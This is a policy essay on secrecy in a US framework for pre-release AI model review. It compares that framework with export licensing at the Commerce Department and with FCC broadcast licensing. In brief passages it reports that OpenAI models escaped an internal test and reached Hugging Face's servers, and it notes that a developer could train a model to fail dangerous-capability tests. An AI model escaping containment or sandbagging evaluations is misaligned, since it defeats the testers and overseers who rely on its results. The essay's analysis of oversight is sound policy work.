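It argued that the matter was urgent because the records would soon be worthless. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release involves another use of rules that outsiders cannot examine. By the time an ordinary lawsuit ended, the decisions that the records explain would be long past. Judges in the same court have sometimes accepted this kind of argument, as when they ordered records on warrantless wiretapping released in time for congressional hearings.

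The science office released the first documents two weeks later. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing legible in the 132 pages beyond the names of two officials. On September 15 the group narrowed its request to four categories of records. On October 30 the cyber director's office replied on behalf of all four agencies that it was withholding every record it had found.

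The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer had earlier told Marcus to expect an agreement on a schedule for production. If the September agreement only set a schedule, the government may have complied by sending its reasons for refusing on time.

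### What the government withheld

The reasons came with an index that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. The 30 records total 60 pages. The most detailed account is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that summarised the documents after Protect Democracy posted them.

One is the framework itself, a Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31. The government gave three grounds for withholding it, and each has a problem.

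- *National security.* The letter warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage". This exemption protects classified material, yet in August a White House official had spoken of the framework as unclassified, telling reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Either the official was wrong, or the government classified some or all of the document afterwards.
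- *Another statute.* The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. It is not obvious how that covers a procedure the government wrote itself.
- *Internal deliberation and privilege.* The exemption covers drafts and advice that precede a decision, and it is hard to apply to a document that an official had called finished. If the companies were shown only a "current draft" on August 4, the government's argument improves. Its separate claim of privilege for presidential communications is also stronger, because that privilege can cover final documents.

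The government also maintained that it could not release any part separately. That is hard to believe of all seven pages. The order had already made public the 30-day limit and the role of the trusted partners, so releasing any sentence in the framework that repeats them could hardly damage national security.

A second record is a draft of the executive order dated May 24, three days after the cancelled signing. The government cited it as its record of legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, and withheld it because it includes discussion with the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law. Governments routinely keep legal advice private, but if this is the only record on the subject, then after the order was signed the agencies may never have written down which statute they were relying on. The index lists no terms for taking part in Gold Eagle.

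The other 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, are emails and one Commerce Department letter to AI companies identifying the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. In July the White House insisted that releases neither required nor received its permission. That may be true of public releases, but officials were evidently clearing individual customers before the framework existed and continued to do so afterwards. The government says it is withholding the names because they come from confidential customer lists. This is its best argument, since companies do keep such lists private, but it doesn't explain why the criteria for choosing the partners must also be secret.

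Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

### Whom the testers answer to

Rules matter less if the people applying them take instructions from someone with an interest in the result. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cited anonymous sources who said a White House office had recently asked officials at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) to report to it informally. The headline referred to concerns about the centre's independence.

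The centre was never as independent as a court. It belongs to a department whose secretary, a presidential appointee, signed the June letter to Anthropic. The order also gives White House officials a part in designing the testing scheme, and they could hardly do that job without hearing from testers. If a test shows that a model can break into a power company's network, somebody in the White House should know that day.

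The arrangement is a concern because the reporting is informal. A formal reporting line has limits that others can check, such as rules on who may ask for a test or see a draft result. An informal one usually leaves no record, so if an official asked the testers to examine one company more closely or rush another's tests, neither company would be likely to find out. There is no evidence that anyone has done this.

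The same arrangement makes the centre's findings less useful to everyone else. A published assessment might have settled the dispute over Fable 5, but only if the testers had some distance from both sides. The closer the testers are to the White House, the less their assessment would do to settle such a dispute.

### The request about British testing

UK AISI is the obvious candidate to act as an outside check on the American tester. But under the White House's September request to OpenAI and Anthropic, which a senior official defended as standing policy, the institute gets access after the American testers.

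The order partly supports the policy. It provides for the US government to see a covered model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", so the British institute has to wait if it is one of those partners. Protect Democracy's complaint describes the 30 days as "exclusive access", but the order does not use the word "exclusive" or mention foreign governments. A developer that shared a model with the British and US governments on the same day would arguably comply with the order's text. The administration has declined to disclose whether any foreign government is a trusted partner, so the British institute cannot check whether it is one.

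The US government has a fair reason for testing first. A new model might be able to attack American networks, and a government would want to know that before giving even a close ally access. But British testers then start later, perhaps by a month, on models that developers may replace within the year. If the two governments test at the same time, each may catch the other's mistakes and omissions. If the British start only after the Americans finish, the developer may be about to release the model, and an awkward finding will be harder to act on. A standing policy that applies to every frontier model at least treats companies equally, but it is also the kind of rule that a published framework would contain.

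### Secret questions and secret rules

The case for keeping tests secret is strong. A model that has seen the questions can score well from memory. If the test measures dangerous abilities, a developer that knows the questions can train its model to fail them while keeping the rest of its ability, so a dangerous model appears harmless. Detailed cyber tasks may also teach an attacker something.

The threshold is harder to publish. If the NSA announced that a model is covered once it can complete seven of ten steps in a simulated break-in, a developer in a hurry could make sure that its model completed only six. The announcement could also show an enemy what the agency fears. But if the threshold is secret, a small developer might not volunteer a dangerous model because it doesn't know the model qualifies. A sensible compromise would be to publish the threshold in words, for example that a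 model is covered if it can break into a defended network without human help, and keep the tasks and scoring classified. The order already permits the agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they would not need a new law to share them, on the same terms, with every developer that can protect them.

None of these arguments covers procedure, such as time limits and appeal routes. Protect Democracy built its lawsuit around this distinction between secret tests and secret rules. In its complaint, it expressly leaves aside the classified benchmarks and thresholds and asks for the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". The coalition asked for more, including standards, some of which the order deliberately classifies.

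| Part of the scheme | What publication could give away | What outsiders could read by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and tasks | Material to train on; ideas for attackers | Nothing, as the order intends |
| Threshold for a covered model | How weak a model must look to escape review | Nothing |
| Kinds of model included | Very little | Anonymous accounts |
| Length of review | Nothing useful | The 30-day limit in the order |
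| What happens when the review ends | Nothing useful | Nothing |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Some help to an impostor | Nothing |
| Names of trusted partners | Confidential customer lists; possible targets | No official list |
| Legal authority | Nothing useful | Nothing beyond the order |
| Way to contest a decision | Nothing useful | No sign that one exists |

The security argument is sound for two or three of these rows, but the government has applied it to nearly all of them. Officials might answer that they need to change the procedure quickly and that published rules would limit them. That is true, but it is an argument for keeping their discretion and has little to do with national security.

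Secrecy may also make the testing worse. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that nobody outside the government can tell whether its framework tests for this kind of failure, so independent testers may duplicate its work or leave a gap that they assume it has filled. Publishing upcoming test questions would give away more than an account of a past incident does, but evaluators would only need to know whether the official tests look for models that escape.

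## Export licensing: deadlines, escalation and weak appeals

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic bypassed a procedure that American exporters have used for thirty years. Companies normally apply to BIS, the department's export-control bureau, for a licence to sell sensitive goods abroad. The licensing rules include much of what was missing in June: time limits, a way to settle disagreements between departments, written reasons for a refusal, and an appeal. Yet in early 2026 a third of the exporters in one survey reported average waits of about ten months or more for decisions that the rules require within 90 days.

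### Ninety days, stage by stage

*Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995), which President Clinton signed as Executive Order 12981, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, which implements it, set the timetable for export licensing. Deadlines in both are in calendar days.

Suppose that Halden, the fictional small developer, wants to send servers containing advanced AI chips to a university in Malaysia. It needs a licence under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November 2026. Within nine days of registering the application in the electronic licensing system, BIS must check the paperwork and either decide the case itself or refer it to other departments.

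The departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department sends nothing in that time, or objects without giving grounds, the rules treat it as having no objection, so the Pentagon can't stop Halden's shipment by ignoring the application.

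If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair the Commerce Secretary appoints. The chair has 14 days to decide. Since 2018, section 4822 of title 50 of the U.S. Code has also let the committee settle cases on a few subjects, including emerging technology, by majority vote. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a group of assistant secretaries, which votes within 11 days. A department then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, a group of cabinet secretaries, which also has 11 days. A department that loses there has five days to appeal to the President.

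The stages add up to 90 days (9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5). A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the other two. The signature requirement discourages weak objections, since few staff will ask a cabinet secretary to appeal a decision about a few servers.

Only the departments can escalate a case, however. Halden may present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but it cannot appeal from that committee to the next one. The President also has no deadline. If BIS fails to resolve the application or refer it upwards by day 90, neither the order nor the regulation provides any consequence, and Halden gets neither a licence nor a refusal it could contest.

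### How 90 days can become 240

The clock stops while Halden answers a request for more information, which is probably the most common reason for a pause. It also stops during delays that Halden agrees to, for instance while it negotiates conditions on the licence. Another reason is a pre-licence check, in which American officials verify that the buyer is real and reliable. The clock also stops for assurances from the buyer's government, consultations required by an international agreement, certain notices to Congress, and some approvals of satellite launches.

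The rules limit some of these pauses. Officials must request a pre-licence check within five days of deciding they need one, and must finish analysing the result within five days. But the check itself has no time limit, and neither does a foreign government's reply. The dates below show what could happen to Halden without anyone missing a deadline.

| Date | Event | Day on the official clock |
|---|---|---|
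| January 4, 2027 | BIS registers the application | 0 |
| January 13 | BIS refers it to State, Defense and Energy | 9 |
| January 22 | Defense asks who will use the servers; the clock stops | 18 |
| February 19 | Halden supplies the answer; the clock restarts | 18 |
| March 1 | Defense wants officials to visit the university, and BIS requests the check; the clock stops | 28 |
| May 20 | BIS finishes analysing the result; the clock restarts | 28 |
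| May 31 | Defense has recommended refusal; State and Energy have not replied, so they have no objection | 39 |
| June 10 | The Operating Committee's chair proposes a condition, and Halden agrees to a pause while it consults the university | 49 |
| August 9 | The university accepts; the clock restarts | 49 |
| August 13 | The chair decides to approve | 53 |
| August 18 | Defense appeals | 58 |
| August 27 | The assistant secretaries vote to approve | 67 |
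| September 1 | No department has appealed, and BIS issues the licence | 72 |

Halden waits 240 days, and BIS finishes 18 days before its deadline. Most of the pauses in the example are reasonable, since somebody should find out who will use the servers and the university may need time to consider a condition. But from the outside, Halden can hardly tell whether a pause is justified or nobody is reading the file.

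The clock has two other weaknesses. It doesn't start until BIS registers the application, which the regulation requires BIS to do "promptly" without giving a number of days. And if an application has a serious defect that BIS cannot correct, BIS returns it "without action", and the clock restarts when the company resubmits.

Pauses probably explain only a small part of the long waits that exporters have reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 54 pre-licence checks in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, while it processed about 30,500 applications in the calendar year. Many exporters say instead that their applications reach the last stage and stay there until the leadership settles its policy. The regulation doesn't list waiting for a policy decision as a reason to stop the clock.

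### Refusals and appeals

Before refusing a licence, BIS must notify the applicant that it intends to do so. The notice must cite the statute and regulation behind the decision, name an official who can discuss it, describe any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider, and explain how to appeal. It must also give the specific considerations that led to the decision, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. In a difficult case, an applicant may therefore learn which regulation its application failed under but very little about why.

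Halden would have 20 days to reply. The refusal becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, without further word, unless BIS has told Halden by then that the decision has changed. Halden would then have another 45 days to appeal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* sends appeals to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. The Under Secretary can choose whether to hold an informal hearing, can delegate the decision to another bureau official, and must decide within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons. The decision is final, and the refusal stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

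This internal appeal is weak because it goes to the Under Secretary, who heads the agency and sets the policy that licensing officers apply. An Under Secretary who took no part in the original decision may still catch mistakes. But a July 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cites reports that the current Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, has been holding up applications to review their documents personally. If those reports are right, an applicant may be appealing to the person who refused the application.

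Silence has different effects at different points in the process:

| Who stays silent | For how long | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A department asked for its view | 30 days | It has no objection |
| A department that lost the last decision | 5 days | The decision stands |
| BIS, after Halden replies to a notice | Until day 45 | The refusal becomes final |
| Halden, after a final refusal | 45 days | It loses its appeal |
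| BIS, on the whole application | 90 days | None stated |
| The Under Secretary, on an appeal | No fixed limit | None stated |

Nearly everyone who deals with the gatekeeper loses something by being late, but the gatekeeper itself does not. So a testing centre could copy this timetable almost word for word and still leave a developer's model untested for a year.

### Why the courts can't enforce the clock

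In most of American government, the Administrative Procedure Act lets people ask a federal court to order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed, or to strike down an arbitrary decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 removes this route by exempting export-control functions from the older act's provisions on court review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). It also exempts them from the provisions on public comment for new rules and on formal hearings. The exceptions concern matters such as civil penalties.

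The executive order doesn't help exporters either, because its last section disclaims any enforceable right, as President Trump's June order on AI testing does. Exporters and officials often call the 90-day deadline "statutory", but it comes from the order and the regulation. The statute, section 4815 of the U.S. Code, calls for licensing decisions "in an expeditious manner" and expresses a nonbinding sense of Congress that 30 days should generally be enough.

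Courts will still hear claims that the government violated the Constitution or that an agency went wholly outside its legal powers, but the second kind is very hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company accused of using forced labour. The company argued that Commerce could not restrict it on human-rights grounds. Because the exemption ruled out ordinary review, the judges asked only whether Commerce had plainly broken a clear legal limit, and thought it probably hadn't. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the Anthropic order, would have faced the same exemption. Even a case that gets past it may depend on classified evidence, which the government can show to the judge alone.

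The exemption also lets BIS change the rules quickly. In November 2026, it extended the suspension of a rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms, citing section 4821 as its reason for not asking for public comment first (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The rule that covers Halden's Malaysian servers took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards, so companies could point out mistakes only while they were already complying.

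### Letters to one company and lists of foreign ones

"Is informed" letters, like the one to Anthropic, take their name from regulations that require a licence whenever BIS has informed an exporter that it needs one. BIS can inform all exporters by amending the regulations, or it can notify a single company. It may give notice orally if written notice follows within two working days. No committee of departments has to vote, and the letter needs no expiry date.

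These letters can be a stopgap. In August 2022 BIS wrote to Nvidia and AMD, the two main American designers of AI chips, to restrict their sales to China, and about six weeks later it published rules that applied to everyone. Until then, a company without a letter could lawfully sell what a competitor could not. When BIS does not publish a rule, this imbalance can last. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 38% of firms in a July 2026 survey complained of the growing use of "non-standard tools" such as these letters.

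Part 756 seems to allow an appeal against such a letter, because the letter is an administrative action and is not among the listed exceptions. But an appeal would have been little use to Anthropic, because the Commerce Secretary had signed the letter it received and the appeal would have gone to his subordinate.

The Entity List, by contrast, is a public list of foreign companies and institutions that the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods, and often any American goods, and BIS usually refuses. A committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or modify an entry.

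One department can therefore block a removal in the committee, even if all the others now think the listing was a mistake. The others can take the dispute to the same higher committees that hear licensing appeals, which decide by majority, but one of them has to choose to do so. A listed company can ask to be removed, but it cannot appeal the answer under part 756. It cannot appeal the listing itself either, because BIS lists companies by amending a regulation and part 756 excludes challenges to regulations. Such a strict removal process makes some sense when the committee is worried about front companies that look respectable for a while. It would be much harder to defend for an American developer whose model failed a test and who repaired the model and wanted a second attempt.

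The voting rule also cannot make the committee act. Warren complained in a letter that BIS had added nobody since October 9, 2025, and cited a Reuters report that it had held off on adding more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks. BIS counts 142 additions in 2025 among its achievements. Warren and BIS can both be right, since those additions came before the pause.

### The backlog

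BIS took 38 days on average to process an application in fiscal 2023. Its own report gives averages of 60 days for 2024 and 62 for 2025, and stresses that 62 is well under 90 days and that a 43-day government shutdown interfered with processing. Warren and the July survey both compare 2025 with 2023 and blame the current administration, but on these figures most of the slowdown came in fiscal 2024, under President Biden.

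The averages leave out the worst cases, however, because they cover only applications that BIS has finished. If BIS approves nine applications in 30 days each and leaves a tenth untouched for a year, its average stays at 30 days until it finishes the tenth. Freezing difficult applications can therefore make the official figure look better for as long as the freeze lasts.

Export licensing nearly froze in 2025. On August 1, Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), based on a Reuters report, described thousands of stalled applications at an agency that two sources called nearly paralysed. Officials told Reuters that the backlog was the worst in more than thirty years. It included Nvidia's licences to sell its H20 chip to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. Delays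 also affected allies, with licences for chip exports to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain taking 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

Two surveys cover export licensing in 2026. Each had 31 respondents, reached through industry groups that want faster licensing, so firms with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

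The first survey, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran from January to March. In its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents put their average review at more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the official limit. About two-thirds of these firms were in the semiconductor industry, and most sold to China, which helps explain why their waits were so much longer than the official average of 62 days. The median wait was 210 days for firms with China as a main market and 135 days for the others, though there were only seven others. Security concerns about China may account for much of the difference, but they can't easily explain the 135-day median for the other firms.

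The second survey, which Zheng reported for the US-China Business Council, a trade association, ran in July. It found that 31% of respondents had licence applications pending for one to two years. Those applications dated from between mid-2024 and mid-2025, so part of the 2025 backlog had still not cleared a year later. In August, Michigan Public's *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) quoted the council's representative as saying, "We've got cases that are waiting for more than a year."

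Staffing is one cause of licensing delays. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff. The bureau's poor workforce planning predates those departures. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, found in 2025 that the bureau had grown from 403 to 585 funded positions over about a decade without assessing its long-term workforce needs. Policy is the other cause. Several firms told CSIS that applications for China seemed to wait at the final stage for guidance from the bureau's leadership, a delay that hiring more licensing officers would not fix.

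It is also unclear whether the committees that settle disputes still meet. Warren asked whether BIS was regularly holding sessions of the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and if not, why not. If the committees do not meet, the escalation deadlines are of little use.

Delay has also led firms to seek information informally, and some told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. CSIS observes that this disadvantages smaller companies. However, 94% of its respondents had more than 500 employees, so it heard very little from the companies that would be hurt most. Halden could not afford such a lawyer. Meanwhile, BIS has reportedly stopped most meetings of its six technical advisory committees, a formal channel through which companies used to explain how a rule worked in practice.

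Congress has few ways to respond because it removed court review of licensing decisions and kept only reporting requirements. By December 31 each year, BIS must send Congress a report that covers processing times, but in July 2026 Senator Warren was still asking for the 2024 edition. A law enacted in August 2025 requires another annual report on licensing for certain restricted customers and countries (Morrison Foerster, 2025). *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill to reform licence administration, introduced by senators from both parties in June 2026, that includes technical advisory committees. CSIS recommends a simpler reform, in which an oversight body would use a live dashboard of licence status or a quarterly report to check whether BIS meets its deadlines. That body could find delayed applications that average processing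 times obscure, without seeing the sensitive details of any application.

### A share of Nvidia's sales

The case of Nvidia's H20 chip shows how much discretion the licensing system leaves officials. Nvidia had designed the chip for China to stay within earlier export limits. In April 2025 the government told the company it now needed a licence to sell the chip there, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July officials promised licences, which got stuck in the backlog. In early August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, and within days the licences began to move. It soon emerged that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales. Trump told reporters he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated him down.

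The published licensing rules don't mention a share of revenue. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, and the Constitution bars Congress from taxing exports. The government could reply that a share of later sales, volunteered by the companies, is not a fee for processing an application. That may be right on a narrow reading, but it would let an agency charge almost anything as long as it collected the money after granting the licence.

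The payment is also hard to justify on security grounds. Nvidia's 15% payment would not make the H20 any less useful to the Chinese army, and if the chip was not useful to the army, there was little reason to require a licence. Officials argued that the sales would serve security by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips, but that argument doesn't require a payment.

At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued any regulation putting the arrangement into effect. In December 2025, Trump announced a similar arrangement for a more powerful chip, the H200, with a 25% share. Tom's Hardware reported that permissions for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia instead required buyers to make matching dollar-for-dollar investments in the United States. Each case needs its own negotiation, which takes up the time of a smaller staff.

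Nvidia and AMD had no reason to sue because they had received their licences. A smaller chip company whose chief executive could not meet the President might have wanted to sue, but section 4821 would have hindered it.

### The case for so much discretion

*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes balancing trade and security as a challenge that Congress and the executive have faced for several decades. The system is strict partly because wrongly refusing a licence loses an American company a sale, while wrongly approving one may give a foreign army a chip that nobody can recall. Smugglers also look for weaknesses to exploit. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

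Silence from BIS doesn't count as approval because a buyer could otherwise flood the office with applications and wait for one to be approved by default. BIS can restrict a chip by letter because a public proposal would give buyers two months to stockpile it. The unanimity rule stops a listed company from getting off the list by persuading a single department. Keeping the courts out spares judges from second-guessing intelligence they have little training to assess.

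BIS defends its slower pace in similar terms. In its annual report, it accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications by granting more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei. From April to December 2025, BIS granted only 16 new ones. If the earlier licences were mistakes, 38 days was too little time to review the applications.

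The argument justifies a refusal, and perhaps a long review, but it does little to justify leaving an application unanswered, and even less to justify the delays on exports to Canada and Japan. Wide discretion also does not always favour security, because it lets officials approve worrying applications as well as delay harmless ones. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Commerce had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

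Counting 90 days of silence as a refusal would be a modest change that keeps most of the protection. No chip would leave the country by default, and the applicant could appeal the refusal, with a right to written reasons once the appeal was decided. The appeal would still need its own deadline and a judge other than the Under Secretary, whose office would have let the 90 days run out.

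## Spectrum licensing: from vague criteria to lotteries and auctions

An export official can approve Halden's servers without having to refuse the next applicant. A broadcasting regulator has a harder job because two nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so licensing one applicant means refusing another. A testing centre has the same problem whenever it has more models than its testers can evaluate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television, has tried hearings, points, lotteries and auctions, usually changing method because the previous one had gone badly wrong.

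### Why radio needed a gatekeeper

When commercial broadcasting began in 1920, the Secretary of Commerce licensed everyone who asked and restricted only the frequency, place and hours. In 1926 a court held that the Secretary had no power to impose even those limits, and broadcasting became chaotic. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, traces the modern system to this episode. Congress declared the airwaves a public resource in 1927 and required a licence to use them. The Communications Act of 1934 passed the licensing power to the new FCC.

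The Act required the FCC to grant a licence if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Congress borrowed the phrase from the regulation of railways and utilities, where officials had to decide whether a town needed another line. It gives little help in choosing between two competent companies that want the same frequency. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court in 1943, rejected the argument that the standard was too vague to be lawful. But it did little to confine the FCC's discretion, in Davis's sense, because almost any choice between two decent applicants could meet it.

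### A hearing for both applicants

In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kilohertz. Two months later Ashbacker Radio asked to move its existing station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency. The FCC found the two stations would cause "intolerable interference" to each other. In June it granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and, on the same day, offered Ashbacker a hearing on its application.

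The offer of a hearing was worth little, because to win, Ashbacker would have had to show that its station could operate alongside Fetzer's, which the FCC had already found impossible, or persuade the FCC to take back a licence it had just granted. Justice Douglas (1945), in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, held that when two genuine applications exclude each other, the FCC must hear both before granting either, since otherwise the right to a hearing "becomes an empty thing".

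Frankfurter dissented, arguing that the FCC was not a court, that it had presumably studied both files, and that Congress had left it free to decide that listeners in Grand Rapids should have their station quickly. He had a point about speed, since joint hearings became notoriously slow. The ruling also left a gap because, as Douglas noted, no regulation seemed to set a closing date for rival applications. Without one, a late rival can always reopen the contest.

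The same thing could easily happen to a developer. Suppose a testing centre gives its one free month to a large company, then invites Halden to explain why it deserves the month more. Halden is heard only after the month has gone. The centre would avoid this by closing applications on a published date and deciding on all of them together.

### Miami's Channel 10

Joint hearings produced a public record, but the commissioners could still choose any applicant who looked respectable on that record. For example, four companies competed for Channel 10 in Miami. The hearing examiner recommended the owner of WKAT, a local radio station, but in February 1957 the commissioners chose Public Service Television, a subsidiary of National Airlines.

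A congressional committee discovered a year later that Commissioner Richard Mack had borrowed at least $2,650 from Thurman Whiteside, an old friend and Miami lawyer who had spoken to him in support of the airline. Whiteside had also given Mack a share of an insurance agency, which later sold the airline's television company a policy with a $20,000 premium. According to Time magazine, the share had brought Mack nearly $10,000 by the end of 1956. Mack denied promising his vote and pointed out that the airline would have won without it. He resigned in March 1958. Time reported that investigators calculated he had received $35,000 in salary and $41,000 from outside sources in two years at the FCC. Nobody was convicted. The first jury could not agree, prosecutors dropped the case against Mack when his health failed, and a second jury acquitted Whiteside.

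The FCC's written decision gave plausible reasons why the airline deserved the licence. The criteria were so loose that officials could have written an equally good decision for a rival.

The scandal also shows how one applicant's lobbying can prompt another's. WKAT's owner testified that he had approached Mack only after learning that Mack was going to vote for the airline. After a new hearing, the FCC disqualified three of the four applicants in 1960, including WKAT. The fourth, L. B. Wilson, received a licence for just four months, so that it would not gain an advantage over newcomers competing for a full term. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears licensing appeals, upheld the decision in *Wkat, Inc., Appellant, v. Federal Communications Commission* (1961), writing that surreptitious attempts to influence a contested case "eat at the very heart of our system of government".

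Similar problems arose in other cities. The FCC reopened a Florida licence after the same congressional inquiry uncovered private approaches (*Jacksonville Broadcasting Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*). In Boston, it found attempts to influence commissioners but no actual influence (*Massachusetts Bay Telecasters Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*). According to the D.C. Circuit in *Worz Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, the contest for an Orlando station was still in court more than ten years after the FCC took the evidence because a lawyer for the winner had privately approached a commissioner.

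### A points formula for station owners

In 1965 the FCC published a policy statement on how it would compare applicants. It had two aims, to spread control of the media widely and to secure the best practicable service. In practice one factor decided many contests: whether the owners would run the station themselves, which the FCC called "integration" of ownership and management. The FCC later turned this into a number. Each owner who would also manage the station scored

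10,000 × (share of ownership) × (weekly hours ÷ 40)²

and the FCC added up the scores. An applicant ahead by 1,250 points had a "clear" advantage, which no amount of experience or local knowledge could overcome.

| Proposed owner-manager | Hours a week | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sole owner, new to broadcasting and to the town | 40 | 10,000 |
| Sole owner, veteran broadcaster and lifelong resident | 36 | 8,100 |
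| Sole owner, part-time | 30 | 5,625 |
| Holder of all the voting power but only 10% of the equity | 40 | 10,000 |
| Sole owner who comes in every morning for three hours | 15 | 0 |

By this arithmetic, an owner who promised 37 hours a week was already clearly behind one who promised 40.

Susan Bechtel applied for an FM station in Selbyville, Delaware, and was the only one of four applicants who did not promise to integrate ownership and management. Her proposed signal would have reached 21% more people than the winner's. The FCC gave her application little attention, and she spent years asking it to defend its policy of preferring applicants who made that promise. Judge Williams (1993) struck down the policy as arbitrary and capricious in *Susan M. Bechtel, Petitioner, v. Federal Communications Commission*.

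The court's most damaging finding was that nobody had checked whether the policy worked. Winners had to report departures from their promises only once, at the end of the first year, and could then sell the station to anyone. Bechtel challenged the FCC to name one winner who had run a station as promised for an appreciable time, and the FCC named none. After 28 years it had no evidence of any of the benefits it had predicted, and Williams thought its reliance on prediction had begun to look "a bit threadbare".

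The formula was also less precise than it seemed. Applying it required judging whether a proposed job counted as management, and the FCC's review board had given opposite answers about much the same job, director of community affairs. Applicants also arranged their ownership and plans to suit the formula. One partner received full credit for a 10% stake that had cost $10. In the Selbyville contest, wealthy retirees promised to move to a small summer town where they had no connections, and best friends who owned a station together swore not to consult each other.

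Williams concluded more broadly that any published list of a good broadcaster's traits would lose its value once applicants started imitating those traits. Much the same problem arises when an AI model is trained on the test used to evaluate it. The ruling did not condemn criteria in general, however. An agency may adopt a policy statement without public comment, but it must then defend the policy whenever someone challenges it in an actual case. The FCC had tried to avoid this by telling Bechtel to wait for a general rulemaking.

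The D.C. Circuit soon returned other awards to the FCC for the same reason, as in *Mazo Radio Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*. In 1997 Congress switched licenses for new commercial stations to auctions. The FCC still uses a point system for non-commercial educational stations, but it gives points mostly for facts it can check, such as whether the applicant is already established locally. Winners must keep the qualifying features for four years of broadcasting. The D.C. Circuit upheld the point system in 2004.

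### Coase's proposal, the lotteries and the auctions

The economist Ronald Coase had argued in his 1959 article "The Federal Communications Commission" that the scarcity of frequencies did not require the government to hand them out, as Congress assumed, since markets allocate land and steel, which are also scarce. He blamed the chaos of 1926 on the lack of property rights, and compared it to the chaos that would result if anyone could plough and harvest the same field. If the government defined rights to use frequencies and sold them, the money would go to the public instead of to licensees, and buyers could trade until each frequency reached whoever could use it most productively. When Coase took the idea to the FCC, one commissioner asked whether it was a joke.

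In 1982, before it authorised auctions, Congress let the FCC choose licensees by lottery, on the theory that among applicants who met a minimum standard it hardly mattered who won. The Heritage Foundation's *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum* describes the usual procedure, in which the FCC announced a window for applications, dismissed unqualified applicants, adjusted the odds for preferred groups, and drew the winners. Entry was cheap, a mobile-phone licence could be worth millions, and winners could sell their licences. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences, many from speculators who never meant to run a network. Bazelon and colleagues found that some winners made tens of millions of dollars, and processing the applications used up much of the time that the lottery was supposed to save.

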